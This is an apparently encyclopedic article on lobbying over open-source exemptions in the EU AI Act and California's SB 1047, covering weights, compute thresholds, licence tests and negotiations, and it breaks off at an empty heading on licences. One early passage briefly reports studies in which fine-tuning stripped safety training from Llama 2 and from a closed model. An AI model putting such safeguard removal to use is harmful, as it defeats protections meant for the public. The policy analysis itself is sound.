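# Open-source exemptions as a lobbying objective in EU and California frontier AI rules

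## Open release and the two sets of rules

An open-source exemption frees openly released AI models from a legal duty that binds other models. Companies, open-source organisations and investors have sought such exemptions, along with several looser forms of relief, mainly in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, that same month. The governor vetoed it a month later, and the state passed a different law, SB 53, in 2025. The case for treating open models separately starts with the fact that rules for the most capable models often assume the developer keeps control of the model after launch, while a developer who lets anyone download the model gives up most of that control.

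### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

The models behind chatbots and coding tools consist mainly of weights, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines as numerical parameters, adjusted in training, that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run or change the model without asking its developer.

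The usual way to change a model is to fine-tune it, or train it further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers do this before release. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a first stage of training on trillions of word fragments, mostly uncurated text from the internet, a second on far fewer but better examples, and a last stage that fits the model to a use such as chat and to human preferences. Outsiders who have the weights can continue the training. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records without sending them anywhere, and a small company can teach it a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training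 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

Both the AI Act and SB 1047 sort models by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. A Commission question-and-answer page puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run in the tens of millions. A 10^26 FLOP run cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, according to the Understanding AI newsletter article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

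Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is only a proxy for capability. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a capable mid-sized model. Understanding AI reported in 2024 that leading labs were releasing mid-sized models that outperformed the largest models of the previous generation.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets one program call another. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. An open-source model has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. People disagree about whether the developer must also disclose the training data.

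Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier models called "open source" are only open-weight, since the release leaves out the datasets and the training pipeline. Eiras and colleagues found much the same in 2024, when they graded 45 language models component by component. Developers were about as likely to publish weights as to withhold them, but they mostly withheld training data and the code and data used for safety testing.

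Licences also vary in the freedoms they grant. Eiras and colleagues gave each licence one point per freedom, up to five. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both long used for ordinary software, scored five. The licence for Llama 2 and Llama 3 scored three because it limited modification and relicensing. It also allowed commercial use only up to 700 million monthly users. Whether such a licence counts as open-source under the AI Act became a separate dispute.

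A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, whatever the licence, but the EU exemption depends on the licence. A model can therefore be beyond its developer's control and still not qualify for the exemption because its licence is not open enough.

### What a developer can no longer do

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, replace the model with a corrected version for everyone at once, or switch it off. Tse and colleagues reviewed a standard set of risk-management procedures for frontier models and marked those that rely on such powers. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, produced their framework together, so it is hard to read as a competitor's argument against open release.

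After an open release, Tse and colleagues write, a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Open release also makes labelling AI-generated content less reliable. A company that serves a model through an API can watermark text or images as the model generates them, but someone running the model on a private machine can skip that step.

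After an open release, the developer can publish a repaired version of the model, but it reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it. A flaw in a popular model can therefore remain in every product built on the old copy.

A developer can open a closed model at any time, but Tse and colleagues write that open weights cannot be "retroactively closed". Taking down the download page does not remove existing copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risks after release as irreversible. Even Eiras and colleagues, who conclude that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, count the inability to roll a model back or force an update as a net negative.

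In some respects, open and closed models differ only in degree. Tse and colleagues note that a closed provider also sees little of what its customers finally do with the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* mentions a study in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Before release, the developer of an open model still chooses the training data, runs the tests, writes the documentation and decides whether to publish. It can therefore meet a legal duty to test or document the model much as a closed developer does. Duties to monitor, correct or recall a released model are difficult for it to meet, and much of the lobbying concerned them.

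### The EU AI Act and SB 1047

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) stresses that this holds "whether for payment or free of charge", so the Act still applies to developers who give their models away. The lower of the Act's two tiers covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Under *Article 53* (European Commission, consolidated text), providers in this tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.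 The upper tier covers systemic-risk models. *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text) presumes that a model belongs there above 10^25 FLOP, though a provider may contest this and the Commission may designate models below the threshold. *Article 55* adds duties to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against cyberattack.

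SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, had one tier and a higher threshold. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 7 February 2024. The version the legislature passed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capacity for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports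 of safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General could sue, and if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but less than half the threshold for a covered model in California's SB 1047. The AI Act has a separate category for open-source models and exempts them from specific duties, while SB 1047 defined covered models by training compute and cost, whether they were open or closed.

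SB 1047 never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that his concerns included which models the bill covered. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

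### Four kinds of relief

Lobbying on behalf of open models is often described as a demand for exemptions, but the relief took four forms:

- Exemption from a duty. *Article 53* spares the providers of open-source models the two documentation duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.
- A narrower scope, which takes a model out of the law entirely. An early version of SB 1047 also reached models that matched the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model, and Wiener dropped that clause and added the $100 million minimum.
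- Transfer of responsibility to whoever modifies the model. In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute.
- Limits on duties to what the developer controls. The final SB 1047 required a full shutdown to stop only the copies and derivative models in the developer's own hands, along with any training still under way.

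Only the exemption mentions open release. A higher cost threshold also helps closed developers, as does limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, although that limit matters most to developers whose models other people are running.

### Who sought it

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the Llama models and so had its own legal exposure. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that the company had gained from outsiders' work on its earlier open-source software. Hugging Face runs a widely used website where developers publish and download models, and some of its staff wrote a guide to the AI Act for open-source developers. The open-source groups include Linux Foundation Europe, which published Osborne's guidance on the Act, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains one of the competing definitions of open-source AI. The investors included Andreessen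 Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that hosted both Wiener and his critics in July 2024. These investors had an interest in the matter because many start-ups build on open-weight models that they could not afford to train.

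## How the EU exemption was negotiated

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, developers of open models had little reason to seek an exemption. The proposal regulated AI systems, meaning finished applications, according to their intended use. It banned a few uses, imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" ones and few on the rest. A model was only a component, and a company that built one into a high-risk product had to make the product comply. Developers of open models began to ask for relief once EU governments, and then the European Parliament, extended the draft to cover models themselves.

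### Models enter the draft

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency leads the drafting. France held it in early 2022, and the *French compromise proposal* (2022) defined a "general purpose AI system" as one its provider intends for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition or answering questions. The definition applied however the provider released the system, "including as open source software".

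The Council kept that phrase in the position it adopted in December 2022. Under that position, many of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, even to a pre-trained model that users still had to fine-tune. The Commission would adapt the details later. The Council mentioned open source only to make clear that the rules covered it.

The US think tank Brookings (2022) had already warned in August that legal liability would undermine the development of open models and could concentrate power over AI in large technology companies. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, defended the Commission's original approach in its *Position Paper AI Act* (2023). It argued that a model alone falls outside the Act because it is not enough to put an AI system into service.

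### Parliament's exemption and the models it left out

By 23 March 2023, the Parliament's draft contained an exemption for "free and open source AI components", which included software, models and data. The exemption did not apply to components that a provider put on the market as part of a high-risk system, a banned system, or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. The exemption's last sentence also excluded general-purpose models.

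In an April letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), eight organisations asked the Parliament to strike that sentence. Open Future, a European think tank that works on openness, signed alongside GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and two non-profits that publish models and training data, EleutherAI and LAION. They accepted that commercial deployments and high-risk uses should face the Act's requirements. Their main example was EleutherAI, which had published 16 language models, with 154 snapshots of each taken during training, so that researchers could study how models learn. The signatories calculated that EleutherAI would have to make nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database if every snapshot counted as a model.

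The Parliament kept the exclusion. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the procedure. Five provisions mattered to open developers:

- Recital 12a exempted open-source components that nobody supplies commercially, except in high-risk, banned or transparency-bound systems.
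- Under Recital 12b, developing components collaboratively or putting them on a public repository did not count as placing them on the market.
- Recital 12c freed the developers of components from any duty to help the companies that build on them.
- Article 2(5e) turned the exemption into binding law but ended by excluding foundation models, the Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.
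- Article 28b set duties for foundation models and expressly included those under open-source licences.

Under Article 28b, a provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts. It also had to control the quality of its training data, document the model, record its use of resources, run a quality management system and keep its documentation for ten years.

A developer who relied on Recital 12b was taking a risk, because recitals explain an EU law but only its articles create duties. When two committees approved the text in May, Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear whether a developer who merely uploaded a foundation model had to comply with Article 28b. The think tank also doubted that the exemption covered many useful AI systems, since most of them rely on a foundation model or interact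 with people.

### The coalition's counter-proposal

Six of the eight organisations followed up on 26 July 2023 with a longer paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The other signatories were Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future. The six organisations now focused on making the duties proportionate and raised specific objections to Article 28b.

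The coalition considered the quality management system the biggest obstacle. Such a system usually assumes a finished product, whose purpose determines the standard it must meet, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A volunteer project typically lacks the people and the money. The clause on independent experts might oblige developers to hire outside auditors, which the coalition called costly and unnecessary for many models, because anyone can already examine an open one. It was also unclear who would keep the ten-year records. EleutherAI, for example, had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity. The coalition added that only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure the resources a training run consumes, and open projects often train on clusters they don't own.

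These objections are persuasive when applied to volunteers, but they barely apply to a company such as Meta, which has lawyers, permanent staff and its own data centres. The argument about auditors is weaker than the others, because public access lets experts examine a model but does not ensure that any will.

The coalition proposed replacing Article 28b's single set of duties with two tiers. The lower tier would require transparency, data governance, technical documentation and a risk assessment for every foundation model that a provider put into service or made available on the market. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold that the AI Office, a proposed EU regulator, would set and review. The lower tier kept the paragraph on risk that mentioned independent experts, so the coalition apparently objected to one reading of that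 paragraph rather than to risk assessment itself.

The six still wanted some form of exemption. They asked the legislators to make clear that sharing components on public repositories would not subject a developer to the Act, and they criticised the sentence that excluded foundation models. If the legislators had accepted both points, a non-profit that only uploaded a model might have escaped even the lower tier.

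### Stability AI, Mozilla and Meta

Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted the rules to depend on how a model was used. Its line-by-line amendments, published as *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, would have counted open sharing as making a model available on the market only if it happened "in the course of a commercial activity". Article 28b would bind only models deployed, or meant to be deployed, in high-risk systems. Other models on the market would have to follow general principles, such as transparency and human oversight, on a best-efforts basis. Stability AI proposed judging a developer's intent from circumstances that included its present or future financial interests, a test that could have covered commercial developers like itself.

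The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put more weight on keeping developers' duties. Its letter of 10 August, *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), listed duties for original developers among the points that negotiators should not give up. It also criticised a clause in the Council's position that let developers avoid responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses in a disclaimer. Mozilla wanted open-source projects to have obligations in proportion to their means, and said in a footnote that it was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial activities. By contrast, Polish Confederation Lewiatan, an employers' group, asked legislators in its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023) to extend the open-source exemption to foundation models outright.

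Meta sent member states a much longer submission. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own working table. Three columns contained the Commission, Parliament and Council texts. The fourth, where negotiators would record their draft agreement, contained "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact and argued that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

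In that document, dated September 2023, Meta rejected rules for foundation models and offered fallback positions for openly licensed ones, including models under "similarly permissive" licences. On a strict reading, that phrase would have excluded Meta's own Llama 2, because its licence had two restrictions that standard open-source licences don't. Llama 2, released that July, had a limit of 700 million monthly users, which Fortune (2023) read as aimed at corporate giants. Meta also did not let people use Llama to train other AI systems, as the Open Source Initiative (2025) later complained in a letter to the Commission. But the licence let nearly everyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. Since "similarly" is a word of degree, Meta could have made a respectable case that Llama 2 qualified, and a stronger one than if the text had said only "open-source".

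### The autumn dispute over model rules

From the summer of 2023, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met in closed talks known as trilogues. At a meeting on 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested good practices such as documentation and testing for all foundation models, with further duties for those with significant impact. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) likened this to the July paper. Microsoft told governments on 13 October that the Act should address only the most capable models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, while Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

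Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a tiered draft on 5 November, according to Tech Policy Press's *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Spain also wanted to abolish the exemption for open-source models, Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

France and Germany had a different reason for opposing the tiers. They wanted the Act to regulate applications rather than models. Italy joined them, and in a joint paper obtained by Euractiv (2023), the three governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Parliament's negotiators would consider a code if basic legal obligations came with it. The Mozilla Foundation was more sceptical of codes. It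 argued in *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* that voluntary commitments had repeatedly failed to change the industry, and it backed tiers that would spare smaller competitors and open-source projects.

Much of the case against model rules came from Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring, which released its first open-weight model in September. Its adviser and chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. O called the proposed rules counterproductive and said they would in effect prohibit European language models. He helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital policy department just over two months after the company was founded, and that it attended a dinner with President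 Emmanuel Macron. Another guest, the founder of the start-up Dust, later wrote that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Like Mistral, it objected to model rules for open and closed developers alike.

By 28 November the Spanish presidency had softened its position on open source. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to ambassadors, the presidency asked whether their governments could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk. The attached draft articles on providers' duties still did not include one.

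### The text of December 2023

A working text of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), leaked during the final talks. Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) reported on it the next morning. The leaked text contained two versions of the exemption, one in brackets because it would be deleted if the other was kept.

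The new version, Article 2(x), exempted open-source models from the whole Act except for the summary of training content and the duties for systemic-risk models. The copyright policy appeared in brackets, so the negotiators had evidently not settled it. To qualify, a model needed "a free and open-source licence", and its developer had to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

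The older version, Article C(4), was among the duties for general-purpose models. It required only a licence that allowed access, use, modification and distribution, and did not include the words "free and open-source". That would have suited Llama better. Open models were still subject to one duty, cited as 1(e), but the list of duties in the same text ended at (d). The reference seems to be left over from the November draft, where (e) was the training summary. If so, Article C(4) would also have exempted open models from the duty to have a copyright policy.

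The two versions also treated the largest open models differently. Under Article D(4), the exemption in Article C(4) did not apply to systemic-risk models, so they would have had to meet every obligation. Article 2(x) subjected them to the systemic-risk obligations but, read literally, still exempted them from the ordinary documentation requirements.

Between the two drafts, the negotiators also lowered the compute threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The training compute of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released the following July, falls between those figures. Where the upper tier began therefore came to matter as much to Meta as the wording of the exemption.

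Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed Euractiv's account of the provisional deal, under which open-source models still had to meet the duties on copyright and training-data summaries. The adopted Act moved the exemption back to the article on general-purpose models. Its licence test combined the two wordings, and systemic-risk models were fully excluded from the exemption.

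### What each party obtained

| Who | Request concerning models | December 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Eight organisations, April 2023 | Extend the exemption to general-purpose models outside commercial use | Covered them without a commercial test, but lifted mainly documentation duties |
| Six organisations, July 2023 | Documentation, data governance and risk assessment for all, with more above a threshold | Two tiers, with risk assessment only in the upper one |
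| Stability AI | Regulate open models by commercial activity and high-risk use | Sorted models by capability and compute |
| Mozilla Foundation | Keep developers' duties, in proportion for small open projects | Kept binding duties and lightened them for open models |
| Meta | No rules for foundation models, or relief for openly licensed ones | Rules for all, with relief that stopped at systemic risk |
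| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct without initial penalties | Binding duties, with codes as a way to show compliance |
| Spanish presidency, early November | No open-source exemption | An exemption |

The December text met most of the six organisations' objections to Article 28b, for closed developers as well as open ones. It did not require a quality management system, independent experts or ten-year records. Providers of systemic-risk models still had to report energy use, but a provider that did not know the figure could estimate it from the computing resources it had used. The lower tier was lighter than the one the coalition had offered to accept, because it dropped risk assessment and data governance.

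Paul Keller's *A Frankenstein-like approach*, published by Open Future on 14 December 2023, welcomed the tiers as very similar to the coalition's own but objected to the exemption that the negotiators had "bolted" onto them. Keller argued that well-run open projects produce documentation anyway, so the exemption relieved them of very little. But it let an open model be less well documented than a closed one, which gave companies that wanted to avoid basic transparency a reason to choose an open licence and ignore its spirit. Keller proposed limiting the exemption to AI systems and regulating models through the tiers.

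The leaked text supports much of this. To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to publish information about the model's architecture and use, which overlaps with the documentation that other providers had to produce. But those providers also had to record how they trained and tested the model, what the evaluations found, and why they made their main design choices. An exempt developer had to publish a summary of training content but could keep the rest of this information private, and nobody can reconstruct that information from the weights.

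Open Future had not always held the position behind Keller's complaint. In April, it signed the letter asking the Parliament to stop excluding general-purpose models from the exemption. Its own analysis in May then favoured baseline duties for open models, and the July paper took the same position. Not everyone in the coalition shared its disappointment with the outcome. In *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023), Creative Commons called the outcome promising compared with the Parliament's text, but reserved judgement until it had seen the final wording.

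### How far lobbying explains the result

Companies had more access than anyone else. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Its 2024 article puts the corporate share for 2023 at 78 percent, lower than the 87 percent implied by the earlier count but still a large majority. The organization is a campaign group that sets out to show corporate capture, and it concedes that little information exists on what lobbyists told members of the Parliament.

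Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence concerns the French and German governments. They repeated arguments that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had put to them, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the final Act "perfectly manageable". Both governments also had their own reason to make these arguments, because they wanted national AI companies to succeed. They lost their main demand, since the deal imposed binding duties on models, including evaluation and incident reports for the largest. Corporate Europe Observatory is probably right that their opposition made the rules lighter, but Aleph Alpha and Mistral are not known to have sought the open-source exemption.

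The exemption more likely came from the Parliament, which had drafted one by March 2023. In a November note written before a negotiating session with the Parliament, the Spanish presidency asked governments where they could be flexible. It listed the exemption beside energy-use reporting, another of the Parliament's concerns, so both look like concessions to the Parliament.

A member of the Open Source Initiative's Brussels staff who had previously worked for the EU claimed to have been "responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" in the Act. The remark came later, during an argument over how to define open-source AI in a forum discussion of the organisation's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. The staff member did not specify an institution or a draft, so the remark could refer to the Parliament's exemption for components or to the December one for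 models. If this is accurate, at least part of the exemption began with someone inside the institutions who was sympathetic to open source, and the groups outside were pressing to widen a provision that already existed.

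## What the EU exemption covers and which licences qualify

The adopted AI Act has one open-source exemption for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. The exemption for systems takes them out of the Act altogether, but its exceptions leave it with little effect. The exemption for models removes three duties for developers who meet conditions on licensing, payment and publication. The best-known dispute has been over whether Meta's Llama licence meets these conditions.

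### Systems and models

According to the European Commission's answers to questions about the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, a file of weights is a model, but a chat program that runs on those weights is a system. A developer who publishes both has to check the exemption for models and the one for systems.

Article 2(12) deals with systems. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless someone puts them on the market or into service as one of the following:

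- a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams
- a system covered by the bans in Article 5, for instance on social scoring
- a system with transparency duties under Article 50, such as a chatbot that must tell people they are talking to a machine, or an image generator that must mark its output as artificial.

These exceptions cover nearly everything the Act regulates at the level of systems. The European Commission treats all remaining systems as minimal-risk and sets no requirements for them. While preparing its original proposal, it estimated that they made up 85 percent of all AI systems. Article 2(12) exempts an open-source spam filter, but the maker of a closed spam filter also has hardly any duties, apart from a general one to support its staff's understanding of AI.

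Article 2(12) does not mention models. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the exemption for them, which has no effect on systemic-risk models.

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
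| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk, incident and security duties, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation probably takes the most work. According to the European Commission, it covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the provider must keep it up to date and hand it over on request. Firms that build on the model get separate documents explaining what the model is for, how to integrate it, and the type and source of its training data.

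The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the authorities on the provider's behalf. Open developers had objected to a similar ten-year record-keeping rule in the Parliament's draft, and the exemption frees them from this one. Only providers outside the EU need a representative, so the exemption frees a French developer such as Mistral from two duties and can free an American or Chinese one from three.

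An exempt developer still has to cooperate with the Commission. The AI Office can ask about an open model, but the developer may not have documentation ready.

The exemption matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the compute thresholds of the two tiers. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so its licence does not affect its duties unless Meta persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. For smaller models, the licence can determine whether the exemption applies. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would have taken about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the upper threshold.

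### The reasons for lifting these duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the exemption. They do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Recital 102 of the Act gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and innovation and create opportunities for growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, together with information on the model's architecture and use, "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency". The Commission concludes that the exemption should cover transparency duties in particular. It adds that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

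The Commission could have applied the same reasoning to test results and energy use, which the weights do not reveal either. Paul Keller of Open Future had objected to this gap in documentation in December 2023.

Transparency is also a poor reason for waiving the requirement to appoint an EU representative. Publishing the weights does not give the AI Office anyone in Europe to contact about a model developed elsewhere. The economic reason is stronger, because a volunteer project abroad might block European users if it had to pay for a representative.

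### What the licence must allow

The Act requires a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, but Article 53 does not define these four rights. The European Commission defines them as follows:

- Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for reasons of safety or security, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
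- Use means that the developer will not rely on its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model, or charge them for using it.
- Modification means that anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- Distribution means that people can pass the model on, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

If the licence leaves out any of these rights, the provider gets no exemption. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a restriction to research or other non-commercial use, a ban on redistributing the model, a requirement to obtain a further licence above a certain number of users, and a requirement to buy a commercial licence for specific uses.

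The Commission accepts "copyleft" terms, which are common in open-source software and require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same or a compatible licence. If a licence has no such term, recipients should be free to license what they build however they choose, including on closed terms. A start-up can therefore fine-tune a model released under such a licence and sell the result as a proprietary product without affecting the original developer's exemption.

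### Charging for the model

Under Recital 103, the developer also may not require payment for access, use, modification or distribution. The European Commission interprets payment broadly, so a developer loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model for free but charges companies or large users, or if it makes people buy support to get the model. The same applies if the model is available only on the developer's own site and the site charges for entry or shows paid advertisements.

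The Commission also treats a requirement to provide personal data as a charge for the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer that collects names and email addresses through a download form, for instance to warn users about a flaw, could therefore lose the exemption if its marketing department also uses the list.

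The Commission allows a developer to sell optional services alongside a free model, including support, plug-ins and a premium version with advanced features, as long as the free model remains usable without them. Payments between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of company, also do not disqualify a model from the exemption.

These rules concern the model, not the company behind it. The Parliament's 2023 recitals had limited the exemption to components not supplied commercially, which left it unclear whether profit-making developers could qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, a very large company can qualify if it gives the model away and earns its money elsewhere. So can an investor-backed start-up that publishes a small model to attract customers for a larger, closed one. Meta could run advertisements on its own chatbot and still meet these rules, as long as people could also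 download the model free and without advertisements.

### What the developer must publish

The developer also has to publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission expects this material to be clear and specific enough for people to exercise the four rights. The information on use must at least cover the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also describe what people need to build the model into a system, such as instructions, tools and suitable settings.

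This replaces part of what the developer would otherwise send to firms that build on the model. Those firms lose the separate information on the type, origin and selection of the training data, although they can still read the public summary. The developer does not have to publish the training data, the training code or the results of safety tests. A careful version of the documentation page that models often have on sites such as Hugging Face would probably be enough.

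### Safety restrictions in a licence

Many developers publish weights together with a list of forbidden uses. The European Commission's guidelines address such lists in two paragraphs that are hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use without restrictions, except those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms. Under paragraph 84, a developer may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A clause that forbids using the model to design weapons would fail under paragraph 80 but pass under paragraph 84.

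Paragraph 84 most likely creates an exception to paragraph 80. It repeats the general rule that a licence must permit use for any purpose, then sets conditions for departing from it. A safety restriction must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups of users. These conditions would be pointless if paragraph 80 ruled out every safety restriction.

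The Act itself is compatible with this reading but does not require it. Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows use but does not add "for any purpose". However, Recital 102 refers to users who can "freely" access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Even if paragraph 84 prevails, it is unclear which use restrictions a licence can include. A ban on developing biological weapons is easy to justify. A ban on political campaigning or giving medical advice is harder, because the developer would have to show that the use poses a significant risk and that a complete ban is proportionate. The Commission does not explain whether one excessive restriction disqualifies the whole licence, so a cautious developer would include few restrictions or none.

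Developers cannot use paragraph 84 to justify commercial restrictions. For example, a ban on training rival models protects the developer's market, and a limit on the number of users restricts customers based on their size, regardless of how they use the model.

Open-source groups have long resisted restrictions on use, including well-meant ones. The Open Source Initiative said that open-source projects could not have complied with some provisions in the first draft of the Code of Practice. The third draft, in March 2025, made acceptable-use policies optional for all general-purpose models. A member of the Initiative's staff argued that there was little sense in copying legal prohibitions into everyone's licence, and that such policies are "pretty much unenforceable" when people run a model on their own machines. This is true of private users, whom the developer cannot see, but it is less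 convincing for a company that openly sells a product based on the model, because the developer can find it and threaten to sue.

### Three licences compared

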